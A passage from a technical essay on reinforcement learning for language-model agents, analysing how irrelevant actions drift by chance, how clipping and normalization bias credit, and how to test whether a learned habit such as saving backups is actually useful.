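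Useful actions do suffer in longer episodes, because they share a limited amount of credit. If a choice has two equally likely options whose pass rates differ by d, it accounts for d²/4 of the return's variance. At a pass rate of 50%, the total variance is 1/4, so the values of d² for all the choices in an episode add up to at most 1. If T choices matter equally, then

d ≤ 1/√T

Switching one of 100 such choices changes the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points, and switching one of 1,000 changes it by at most about 3. Under RLOO with groups of eight, a useful choice's accumulated gain then exceeds its noise only after about T/7 updates, where T is the number of choices. That is 14 updates for 100 choices and 143 for 1,000. In this example, with a separate logit for each choice and a known average return, the noise scale is at least T − 1. It grows with T because each useful choice gets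 less credit, not because any one logit gets noisier.

When rewards are summed over the steps, the return itself becomes more variable as episodes get longer. If each step adds an independent reward with variance σ², the return has variance T · σ², and under RLOO the variance of the backup's update also grows in proportion to T. If the rewards rise and fall together, the update's variance grows in proportion to T². GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the returns, which keeps the noise constant but shrinks the credit for improving any one step. With independent rewards, that credit falls as 1/√T.

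When updating an action's probability, a trainer can ignore the rewards earned before that action, since the action cannot have caused them. As *The Optimal Token Baseline* explains, this removes about half of the reward noise on average over an episode. It removes none for the first action, because all the rewards come after it, and none for any action if the only reward is a final score.

### Early actions under a perfect baseline

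Even a baseline that gives the exact pass rate at every point would leave early actions with the most noise. Suppose an agent diagnoses a fault correctly half the time. It passes 90% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 10% of the time after a wrong one, so its overall pass rate is 50%.

Before the diagnosis, the best baseline is 0.5 and the average squared advantage is 0.25. Afterwards, the baseline is 0.9 or 0.1, and the average squared advantage is 0.09 either way. An irrelevant action after the diagnosis therefore typically moves only 60% as far as the same kind of action before it. In general, the average remaining variance never rises during an episode, because the agent's history contains more of what determines the result.

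A group baseline has no such effect. In a large group it stays near 0.5 for the whole episode, so an irrelevant action in the last step has as much noise as one in the first. After a wrong diagnosis it is worse than no baseline, with an average squared advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.10. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues grouped points in different episodes where the agent had seen identical results, and estimated the gap between the pass rate at those points and the fixed baseline. The gap could become much larger as they allowed more turns.

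Zheng and colleagues argue that the noise still depends on episode length even with a well-trained critic, because the gradient sums over all the actions. This is right when the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline. If a perfect critic's prediction also replaced the rest of the return, an action that didn't affect the outcome would leave the prediction unchanged and get an advantage of zero.

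### What discounting changes

Discounting multiplies a reward k steps after an action by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. If the rewards at each step are independent with variance σ², the return credited to an early action has variance of at most σ²/(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.99 this is about 50σ², however long the episode. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) proves a similar result for the whole gradient. The bound on its variance stays finite as T grows if rewards are discounted and those from before each action are left out, but the bound for REINFORCE does not.

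Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this kind of noise in a task of labelling handwritten digits. Each label earned an immediate reward of 1 or 0 and had no influence on later digits, so any later reward credited to it was pure noise. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is roughly the number of steps over which credit extends. The squared weights on the later rewards add up to

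γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = (h + 1/h − 2) / 4

The formula for the gradient's variance has the same form, with a fixed part plus a part proportional to h + 1/h − 2. The second part is zero at h = 1, where each label gets only its own reward. As h rose to 256, the number of labels needed for 99% accuracy grew almost linearly, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. In a task designed so that length has no other effect, this is good evidence that irrelevant rewards slow learning in proportion to their number.

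Discounting helps less when the only reward is a single score at the end. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the whole advantage of an action 200 steps before the end by 0.99^200 = 0.13, which reduces useful credit and noise equally. It also penalizes extra steps. If saving a backup adds a step, the discounted return falls by 1%, so the choice now affects the return. Jiang and colleagues note that training with a single final score typically uses no discount, and Wei and colleagues used none.

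### Noise from other actions through shared weights

In a real network, an update for one decision also changes the logits of others. For a two-option decision at step t, let kₜ be the gradient of its logit with respect to the weights. One episode changes the weights by α · A · (yₜ − pₜ) · kₜ on account of that decision. The resulting change in the first action's logit is proportional to the overlap cₜ = k₁ · kₜ. With units chosen so that k₁ · k₁ = 1, the total change is

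Δz₁ = α · A · [(y₁ − p₁) + Σ cₜ (yₜ − pₜ)]

where the sum runs over steps 2 to T. A common advantage multiplies all the terms, which might suggest that they add up in one direction. They don't, because the agent takes each later option sometimes more and sometimes less often than its probability predicts, and the signs of yₜ − pₜ vary accordingly.

If all the decisions are irrelevant, the advantage is independent of them, and the products between different steps average zero as before. For a group of G episodes, this gives

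Var(Δz₁) = α² · (average squared advantage) / G · [p₁(1 − p₁) + Σ cₜ² pₜ(1 − pₜ)]

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for random rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. The update has mean zero, and its covariance is the covariance of the summed score functions multiplied by the average squared advantage and divided by G.

If every choice is even and every overlap equals c, the other actions multiply the variance by 1 + c²(T − 1). The first action's typical change, compared with its own noise alone, is then:

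| Overlap c | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.41 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 15.8 |

The variance grows in proportion to the episode length T, and small overlaps with many actions can add more variance than the action's own sample. Negative overlaps add as much as positive ones of the same size, because the formula squares them.

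Linear growth is also the upper limit when the final score is bounded and the agent samples from the policy that the trainer is updating. This holds even if later decisions matter and depend on one another. For example, an agent might decide once whether to write comments and then follow that decision in every file. Its later choices are then nearly certain given the history, so their score functions are close to zero and the decision is not counted again in each file.

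Each token's score function averages zero given the history, so the average product of any two is zero. *The Optimal Token Baseline* uses this property, but it also simplifies its calculations by assuming that the score functions of different tokens tend to point the same way. If they did so on average, the variance would grow with T². Their average product would then be positive, which contradicts the zero average. The paper acknowledges that individual products can be negative. The assumption may be a workable shortcut for choosing a baseline, but it is not evidence that the variance grows with T².

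Suppose rewards are summed over an episode of T steps. If the step rewards are independent, so that the average squared advantage grows with T, and noise from shared weights adds another factor of T, the first action's variance grows with T². If the step rewards rise and fall together, it grows with T³, as the variance of the whole gradient does.

A mismatch between the sampling and training programs can also make the squared error grow with the square of episode length. In the earlier example, the agent saved a backup 11% of the time but the trainer used 10%, so the average error was 0.01. Over T similar choices, such errors add up to 0.01 · T, while the random part is typically 0.31 · √T. The systematic part becomes larger after about 1,000 choices, and its square grows with T². Group advantages cancel the systematic part if it is the same in every episode, but the T² term remains if the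 mismatch persists within an episode and differs between episodes.

It is less clear how large the overlaps are in a trained language model. Mao and colleagues show that updates from one context can have large effects in another. They trained OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on coin-flip rewards for 500 updates. The prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When random tokens replaced the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

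The effect of a given set of random updates also depends on the model's weights. In another experiment, two checkpoints of the model were trained on the same responses and coin flips. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 percentage points over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7. These results show strong effects through shared weights, but across different prompts rather than different steps of an episode. The setup also excluded the least likely tokens when sampling and pulled the model towards its starting point, so chance may not explain all of the change.

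### More choices, more coincidences

In a longer episode, more irrelevant actions can correlate with the outcome by chance, even if no single action becomes noisier. Suppose an agent makes the same 1,000 irrelevant choices in each of eight episodes, independently and with even odds between two options. For each choice, the probability that it takes a given option in every passing episode and in no failing one is 1/2⁸ = 1/256, whichever episodes pass. On average, about four of the 1,000 choices will match the results exactly, and the chance of at least one such match is 98%. About four more will match the results in reverse.

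*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an identity for how far such choices move. With pass-or-fail scores, the GRPO update for one prompt is the average score function of the passing episodes minus that of the failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's returns. For a single first choice, the difference is the share of passing episodes with the option minus the share of failing episodes with it. This difference reaches its maximum of 1 when every passing episode has the option and no failing episode does. If that happens when four of eight episodes pass, the option's logit rises by 0.5 times the learning rate, which is 2.8 times the typical change for an even choice.

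When only one episode passes, a rare option is more likely than a 50/50 option to match the outcome by chance, appearing in the passing episode and no others. In the earlier group of eight with one pass, the 10% backup had a 4.8% chance of doing this. Out of 1,000 such options, about 48 would match, and each would get the large update that comes with a rare pass.

The next group brings new coincidences, usually for other choices, so one match is not a lasting trend. Over a training run, however, some random walks go much farther than others. If the accumulated changes in the logits are approximately normal, the expected numbers are:

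| Independent even choices | Exact matches, group of 8 | Exact matches, group of 16 | Largest rise among the walks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.015 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 0.15 | 3.9 |

At the earlier settings (1,000 updates, groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.1), a choice that starts at 50% and drifts up by one standard deviation ends at about 64%. Out of 1,000 such choices, the one that rises the most ends at about 84%, or about 55% if 100 prompts share each logit. Larger groups make exact matches much rarer, but the spread of the walks shrinks only with the square root of the group size. Giving an episode ten times as many choices increases its largest walk by less than one standard deviation.

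Real choices are not independent, so there are fewer separate chances for an exact match or a large drift. If the 1,000 choices come in 100 blocks of ten that always go together, the expected number of exact matches is still 3.9, but the matches come ten at a time and about two thirds of groups contain none. The largest walk shrinks from 3.2 standard deviations to 2.5. If every pair of walks instead has correlation r, the expected largest rise is 3.2 · √(1 − r), or 2.3 for r = 0.5. Shared weights create such correlations, so related habits can drift together even though extreme individual movements are less common.

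An episode has far fewer chances for a coincidental match with the outcome than it has tokens. Most tokens are nearly certain, and an option with a probability of 99% appears in all four passes and none of the four failures in only about one in 100 million groups. A match also means little unless the agent faces the same choice in several episodes, and after a few steps the histories usually differ. The relevant chances therefore come from recurring habits, such as whether to save a backup or rerun a test, that remain uncertain and can vary separately.

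## When clipping and normalization make the expected credit nonzero

The proof that an irrelevant action gets zero expected credit applies to the plain estimator, which draws fresh episodes from the current policy, updates once, and multiplies each score function by an advantage that does not depend on the action. Real training programs depart from this estimator in several ways, some of which give an irrelevant action a nonzero mean change. Even a small mean change matters in a long run, because a consistent bias accumulates faster than random drift.

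### Clipping and the second update

Generating episodes is slow, so many trainers collect a large batch, split it into minibatches and update the policy once on each. From the second minibatch on, the policy is no longer the one that generated the episodes. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio

ρ = (action's current probability) / (its probability when the agent took it)

The update is then A · ∇ρ, the advantage times the gradient of this ratio. Clipping sets the update to zero when A is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε, or when A is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. A common value for ε is 0.2.

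On the first minibatch the policy has not changed yet, so ρ is 1 for every action and clipping has no effect. The gradient of ρ is then the score function, so this is the plain update, and its expected credit is zero.

Now suppose the first update happened to raise the backup's logit by 0.22, which takes its probability from 10% to 12.2%. The ratio for a backup is now 1.22, just over the limit. The second minibatch contains different episodes, but they come from the old policy, so 10% of them include a backup. If half of all episodes have an advantage of +1 and half −1, the contributions to the logit, in learning rates, are these:

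| Episode | Share | Change in logit | Contribution, no clipping | Contribution, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, advantage +1 | 5% | +1.07 | +0.053 | 0 |
| Backup, advantage −1 | 5% | −1.07 | −0.053 | −0.053 |
| No backup, advantage +1 | 45% | −0.12 | −0.053 | −0.053 |
| No backup, advantage −1 | 45% | +0.12 | +0.053 | +0.053 |
| Total | | | 0 | −0.053 |

Clipping removes the rewarded backups and keeps the penalized ones, so the backup loses probability on average.

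The first update could just as easily have lowered the logit by 0.22. The probability would then be 8.2% and the ratio 0.82, which is still inside the limits, so the second update would leave the logit unchanged on average. Over both cases, the second update lowers the backup's logit by an average of 0.027 times the learning rate, although the backup has no effect on the outcome.

Clipping treats rises and falls differently because its limits are proportional to the old probability. The backup's probability reaches its upper limit of 12% after a logit rise of 0.20, but reaches its lower limit of 8% only after a fall of 0.24. Skipping the backup starts at 90% and has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. If both options start at 50%, these effects cancel. Clipping therefore favours whichever option is already more common, and the effect accumulates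 because each batch starts from the policy the last one produced.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) derived this effect for language models and called it clipping bias. In the paper's example, a token with probability 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, while a token with probability 2% hits its limits at 1.6% and 2.4%.

Some trainers also make more than one pass over the same episodes. This makes the expected credit nonzero even without clipping, because the second pass starts from a policy those episodes have already changed. To a first approximation, this effect favours the rarer option, whereas clipping favours the more common one.

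### Dividing by the spread of the returns

When a decision doesn't affect the outcome, its expected credit stays at zero even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the advantages still depend only on the returns. The division can make the expected credit nonzero when options have the same average return but different distributions, such as a cautious repair that always scores 0.1 and a rewrite that scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise.

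GRPO favours the repair in a group of two, and a somewhat larger group doesn't help. If one episode uses the cautious repair and all the others use the rewrite, the repair's average advantage is:

| Group size | Average advantage of the cautious repair |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.80 |
| 8 | +1.16 |
| 16 | +0.76 |
| 64 | +0.04 |

In a group of eight with one repair and seven rewrites, there is a 48% chance that all seven rewrites fail. The returns are then seven zeros and one 0.1, and dividing by their spread gives the repair an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get for a perfect score. In a group of 64, at least one rewrite nearly always succeeds and the spread hardly varies, so the bias almost disappears.

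This bias requires a lopsided score distribution; a difference in spread isn't enough. Suppose a safe option always scores 0.5 and a risky one scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Swapping the risky option's zeros and ones gives an equally likely group in which every advantage has the opposite sign, so the advantages of both options average zero. Partial credit on hard tasks easily produces a lopsided distribution.

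Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that because normalization is nonlinear, equal expected rewards can give unequal expected advantages. They trained models to write Python programs and flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns, all with the same expected reward. An eight-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.90 with clean rewards, 0.89 when the flips hit every episode in a group together, and about 0.86 when they hit episodes separately. Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages, so the average advantage is still 0.8 times the clean one. The patterns that flipped episodes separately had only two seeds each and also changed the noise, so how much of the gap comes from normalization is unknown.

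*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "difficulty bias" for the extra weight that the same division gives to very easy and very hard prompts. This weighting changes how much the policy learns about useful actions from each prompt, but it can't change the probability of an irrelevant action on average.

### Lengths and optimizers

Many versions of GRPO also divide an episode's update by its number of tokens. Suppose an irrelevant action lengthens the episode from 2,000 tokens to 2,500, and the agent faces the choice just after a correct diagnosis, when its average advantage is +0.8. The shorter option gets 0.8/2,000 per token and the longer one 0.8/2,500, so training favours the shorter one. After a wrong diagnosis, the average advantage is negative, so training favours the longer one. Dr. GRPO drops this divisor.

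Adam can also make the expected update nonzero, because it divides each gradient by a running average that includes that gradient. This shrinks rare large gradients slightly more than frequent small ones. For a gradient that is +7 one time in eight and −1 otherwise, the resulting average update is about a thousandth of a typical step once training is under way. The first update is an exception because Adam then uses only the sign of each gradient.

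### Training on coin flips

Random rewards give the cleanest test of these effects because they don't depend on the actions. Normalization therefore can't favour one action over another. Dividing by length can't either, since Mao and colleagues prove that the average update stays zero for any fixed set of responses. Clipping can still favour some actions, so a behaviour that changes in the same direction across runs would point to clipping or some other flaw in the trainer. Changes whose direction varies between runs would look like drift.

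Shao and colleagues ran this test with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 with probability one half. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, improved by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers instead improved it by 29.1 points. Random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, after accuracy had fluctuated for a while. At 0.001, only about one group per batch contained any reward. Random rewards mostly did not help models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

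Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, roughly twice as often as answers without. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. This increase plausibly caused much of the improvement in accuracy, because making the model begin with a sentence about using Python was enough to raise its accuracy to 64.4%.

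Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping bias amplified a habit that was already common. They tested this by removing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the program, enlarging the minibatch to the size of the whole batch, and shrinking the batch to the size of a minibatch. With the last two methods, the trainer made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. None of the three reliably increased code use or accuracy over 650 training steps. The average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

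The evidence from runs without clipping is less clear than this suggests. When clipping was deleted, results varied enormously between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The runs with adjusted batches stayed within a stable range, but they made one update per step where the original made eight. Fewer updates reduce both drift and clipping, so either reduction could explain the stability.

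The gains with clipping are harder to attribute to chance. The runs at all four nonzero reward probabilities ended well above the starting accuracy, which would happen one time in 16 if each run were equally likely to rise or fall. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they say they show that the clipping bias exists and can amplify such habits. The derivation and the token probabilities support a push towards common behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that this push produced the gain in accuracy.

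The model may also have seen the test problems in its earlier training, which is called contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute over contamination and calls it open. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 competition. Memorized answers could explain why a shift in behaviour raised the score so much, but not why training on random rewards shifted the behaviour.

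### Four algorithms and a two-armed bandit

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used random rewards to compare RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems. REBEL, which approximates a natural-gradient step, uses regression to make differences in log-probability between two responses match differences in their rewards. RLOO and REBEL improved the model with correct rewards and left its accuracy flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed the accuracy considerably with random rewards, and GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another.

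Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping and normalization, which can stop an algorithm from following the true gradient. With random rewards, normalization adds no push on average. A rise on one seed and a fall on another is what drift would produce. Clipping bias should favour the same common behaviours each time training starts from the same model, so opposite results from two seeds are poor evidence for it.

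The flat curves also don't prove that RLOO and REBEL are immune to drift. If expected credit is zero, the average over many seeds should stay flat, but individual runs can still wander. RLOO runs wander less than GRPO runs at the same learning rate because RLOO's advantages for coin-flip rewards are about half as large. The results also aren't directly comparable with Shao's because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the runs used a fifth of Shao's learning rate, half the batch size, a different training set and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

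Oertell and colleagues obtained the stronger result without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options, in which both options had the same expected reward. Training with REINFORCE produced no preference, while training with GRPO produced a preference for whichever option was more likely at the start. Clipping pushed in the same direction in the backup example. The bandit has no shared weights or memorized answers, so little besides clipping could produce this preference, although normalization could contribute if the two options' rewards had different distributions.

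### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues accept that clipping affects the policy but deny that it explains the gains. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Shao's settings, except that their prompt asked for the final answer in a box. Over several runs with clipping and several without, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which is nearly the opposite of what Shao's team saw.

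Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the size of the effect. Clipping was active on no more than 0.2% of tokens. At these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and they conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful signal.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio, because the unclipped part averages zero over many updates and the correction may not. If the correction pushed steadily in one direction at a seventeenth the size of the noise, it would overtake the accumulated noise after 17², or about 290, updates. A 300-step training run at these settings makes 2,400 updates. The bound also compares values of the objective, whereas the weights move along its gradient. The correction may well be much smaller than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't rule out an effect over a whole run.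 The repeated runs are better evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains.

The runs do agree on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over its options. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The fall fits their theory, the token probabilities that Shao's team measured, and the bandit. This fall is the best evidence of a systematic push in a full language model, because entropy moved in the same direction in repeated runs.

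The rise without clipping needs no push at all. For a choice between two options, one with probability p, Chen and colleagues show that the sign of the average change in entropy after one small unclipped update is opposite to that of

1 + (1 − 2p) · ln(p / (1 − p))

Entropy falls on average if p is between 17.6% and 82.4% and rises if the choice is more lopsided. The cause is the same softmax curvature that slightly raised the backup's average probability. Most tokens in a language model's output are lopsided choices, so noise alone can make the policy less certain at first.

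R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, also improved, both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily early in training on AIME competition problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress on the same kind of problems. A smaller Qwen mathematics model gained little from the easier training set.

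These results make it unlikely that the effect is specific to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They are weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of it on MATH-500 in both the distilled Llama model's base model and its teacher.

They argue that strong models lose less from wrong rewards. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, rewarding them correctly would give those n responses a total of n(G − n)/G above the group's mean reward. Assigning rewards by coin flip reduces this total by an amount they call damage, which shrinks as a strong model gets more answers right. But the average damage is also n(G − n)/G, so the correct responses receive zero credit on average, however strong the model is. The variance of the damage, n(G − n)/(4G), does explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models. In a group of 16, this variance is 1 with eight correct answers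 and 0.44 with 14.

Mao and colleagues also raise an empirical objection. They trained two checkpoints on identical responses and coin flips, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers was the same for both and can't explain why the later checkpoint gained much more.

### Many seeds

Mao and colleagues did hundreds of training runs, whereas most of these disputes are based on only a few. They started from OLMo-2 checkpoints saved at different points in the model's original training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test answers can't explain the gains. They made one update per group of four responses, which should keep the clipping ratio at 1.

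In practice the ratio differed slightly from 1 because the program computed the old and new probabilities in different modes. Only 0.24% of updates in the main experiments contained any token outside the clipping limits. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no update did, and some of the runs trained on random rewards still improved, so clipping is not necessary for a gain.

The results varied widely. At one checkpoint that started at 13.5% accuracy, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Across the 12 checkpoints from the later stage of the model's original training, the average change over eight runs ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Drift that sometimes leads to a useful habit fits these results better than a steady push, which should affect runs from the same checkpoint more evenly.

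An average gain of 26.8 points is compatible with a zero average update because accuracy isn't a linear function of the weights. Weight changes that average zero can still shift the average behaviour, as with the backup's probability, and Mao and colleagues note that the shift can go either way. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more, so equal chances of moving in either direction can produce a large average improvement. The same reasoning weakens the one-in-16 calculation for Shao's four runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started well below what it could do with a different opening sentence, so random changes may have been more likely to help than to hurt.

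In these experiments, the random-reward runs included a penalty that was meant to keep the model near its starting point but could have pushed it in a consistent direction. Mao and colleagues explain that the penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the starting point and only makes each sampled token less likely. This effect would average to zero if the sampler followed the policy exactly, but the sampler excluded the least likely tokens, so the penalty shifted some probability to them from the tokens the sampler allowed. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.01, and the runs with correct rewards didn't use the penalty, so its effect on the gains is unknown.

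The number of seeds also matters for the models that seemed not to respond. If none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Shao and colleagues reported that OLMo 2 did not improve when trained on random rewards, but Mao and colleagues later found large gains in some runs from checkpoints of the same model. The tasks and settings differed, but one flat curve is weak evidence that a model can't improve this way.

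## Telling chance drift from correlation and hidden usefulness

Suppose the coding agent saved a backup in 10% of its episodes before training and saves one in 60% after, and the tests still never open the copy. Sampling noise could have caused the rise, but so could several processes that push the probability in a definite direction. You can't tell which from the final probability alone.

The size of the change is some evidence of whether it arose by chance. At the earlier settings (groups of eight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate logit for the choice), only about one run in twenty leaves the range from 5% to 18% within 1,000 updates, so a rise to 60% in that time would be strong evidence against chance. But in a real network, nobody knows in advance how far noise moves a given choice, and the surest way to find out is to repeat the run.

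### Five explanations for the same habit

If the rise was chance drift, the backup never had any expected credit, and in another run it might have become rarer instead.

A second possibility is that shared weights tie the backup to behaviour that earns credit elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. When OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with these words higher than those without them in 76.2% of datasets. That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for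 supervised training, which would have spread the habit further. The comparison of scores doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the reward, since outputs containing them may have been more playful throughout. Rescoring the same output with the word replaced would test that.

A useless action can also become more frequent because something earlier in the episode makes both the action and success more likely. Suppose half the agent's episodes begin with a careful plan, which raises the pass rate, and the agent saves a backup in 30% of those episodes and 10% of the others, or 20% overall. If training raises the share of episodes with careful plans to 90%, backups rise to 28%. This increase comes entirely from training reinforcing the plan, and after any given history the agent is exactly as likely to save a backup as before.

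The policy draws each action at random, given the history. If you hold fixed everything the agent has read and written, nothing hidden can influence both the draw and the result, so an action that still goes with a higher expected return must be causing it. Across different tasks, an action can go with a higher return without causing it. Suppose the agent saves a backup in 30% of easy episodes and 10% of hard ones, and passes 90% of easy episodes and 10% of hard ones whether or not it saves one. With equal numbers of easy and hard episodes, those with a backup pass 70% of the time and the rest only 45%, but the backup's expected credit is still zero on both kinds of task.

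A backup can also affect the outcome without being used, because an agent that has read in its own text that a copy exists may attempt a more thorough repair. If this raises the pass rate from 50% to 55%, the backup's expected credit is about 0.0045 times the learning rate per update, roughly a fifth of the credit for reading the error log. Someone who checked only whether the agent opened the copy would wrongly conclude that the backup was useless.

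Rare usefulness is harder to detect. Suppose the agent deletes a file by mistake in one episode out of 200, and a backup turns that failure into a pass. The resulting credit is only 0.00045 learning rates per update. With RLOO and groups of eight, this credit takes about 16,000 updates to exceed the noise, or 160 if 100 prompts share the logit. In a shorter run, chance mostly determines whether the agent makes backups more or less often, even though they help.

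Finally, the backup may have been useful earlier in training. Suppose the agent used to delete files so often that making a backup raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average update would raise the probability of making a backup from 10% to 50% in about 660 updates. If the agent then learns to stop deleting files, the expected credit for the backup falls to zero, so its probability stays at 50%, apart from drift, even though the backup no longer affects the outcome.

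### Repeating the run and forcing the action

Psychologists faced the same problem with pigeons. Skinner (1948) reported in *Superstition in the pigeon* that when food arrives regardless of what a bird does, the bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing at the time, which makes that behaviour more likely to coincide with food again. Steele (2019) points out that this explanation predicts different birds will acquire different habits. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) tested this prediction by feeding pigeons at fixed intervals. The birds behaved very similarly just before each feeding, which suggests that the feeding schedule itself elicited the behaviour.

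The equivalent test for a language model is to train several copies from the same starting weights with different random seeds. If a habit drifts only by chance, it should become more common in about half of the runs and less common in the others. Eight runs would all move in the same direction only one time in 128. The comparison should use logits, because softmax makes a rare action's average probability rise slightly even under pure chance. A shared direction makes chance drift unlikely, but it doesn't show that the action is useful, since clipping or shared weights could also cause it.

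Training with larger groups also helps distinguish chance drift from real credit. If the action receives real credit, the average change across runs should grow relative to the spread between runs, with or without Adam. If the drift is due to chance, the average should stay near zero at every group size.

To measure the action's effect directly, a tester can stop the agent at the point of choice, make one copy save a backup and the other skip it, and let both finish. At a pass rate near 50%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 800 episodes with each option, and detecting a difference of half a point takes about 80,000. A test on a few hundred tasks therefore can't rule out that the backup occasionally helps, so it makes more sense to look at episodes in which the agent deletes a file.

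The tests should use tasks like those in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level and learned to run right. If someone moves the coin, running right looks pointless, but it earned reward throughout training. Repeating the test on saved checkpoints can also show whether an action was useful earlier in training.

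| Explanation | Same direction across runs | Effect of forcing a backup, final agent | Effect of forcing a backup, earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance drift | No | None | None |
| Shared weights or a common cause | Yes | None | None |
| Effect through the agent's own text | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Rare usefulness | Yes, given enough runs | Very small | Very small |
| Usefulness earlier in training | Yes | None | Yes |

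For reasoning text, some substitutes that need less computation measure how a change to the text affects the probability of the answer. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) does this by hiding one stretch of reasoning at a time. In its example, ordinary training gives a calculation such as "23+45=68" the same update as the filler "Let me think", whereas this method correctly identified calculations as more important. Giving the important stretches more weight in training improved accuracy on school mathematics problems, and reversing the weights reduced it. This is evidence that the measure captures something the models use.

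Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three measures. One removes the reasoning altogether, another rewords it, and a third replaces it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. If p is the probability of the answer with the original reasoning and q its probability without any, the first measure is

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / (−ln p − ln q)

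The measure is 0 if removing the reasoning makes no difference, and 0.74 if the answer's probability falls from 90% to 50%. The replacement test is useful for strange filler, because a model might benefit from the extra computation it does while producing tokens, even meaningless ones. Liu and colleagues checked the measures on models they had deliberately trained, with supervised examples, to reason in defective ways. The measures can therefore detect known defects, but habits that arise in reinforcement learning may be less clear-cut. Also, a change in the answer's probability changes the return only if it affects whether the answer is right.

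None of these text tests can separate chance drift from the effects of shared weights, because forcing the action changes nothing in either case. A comparison with the exact gradient can separate them approximately. Computing that gradient exactly would require summing over every episode a language model might produce, which is infeasible, but a trainer can estimate it by holding the weights fixed and averaging the update over many fresh episodes, as Wei and colleagues did in their control tasks. The inner product of this average update with the gradient of the backup's logit gives the logit's mean change from all sources. Forcing the action gives the part due to the decision itself, and the remainder comes from other decisions. Adding up the mean changes over many checkpoints gives the movement to expect without noise. This takes a lot of compute, and the separation is imperfect because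 an early chance movement can change later average updates.

### Reasoning that outlasts its use

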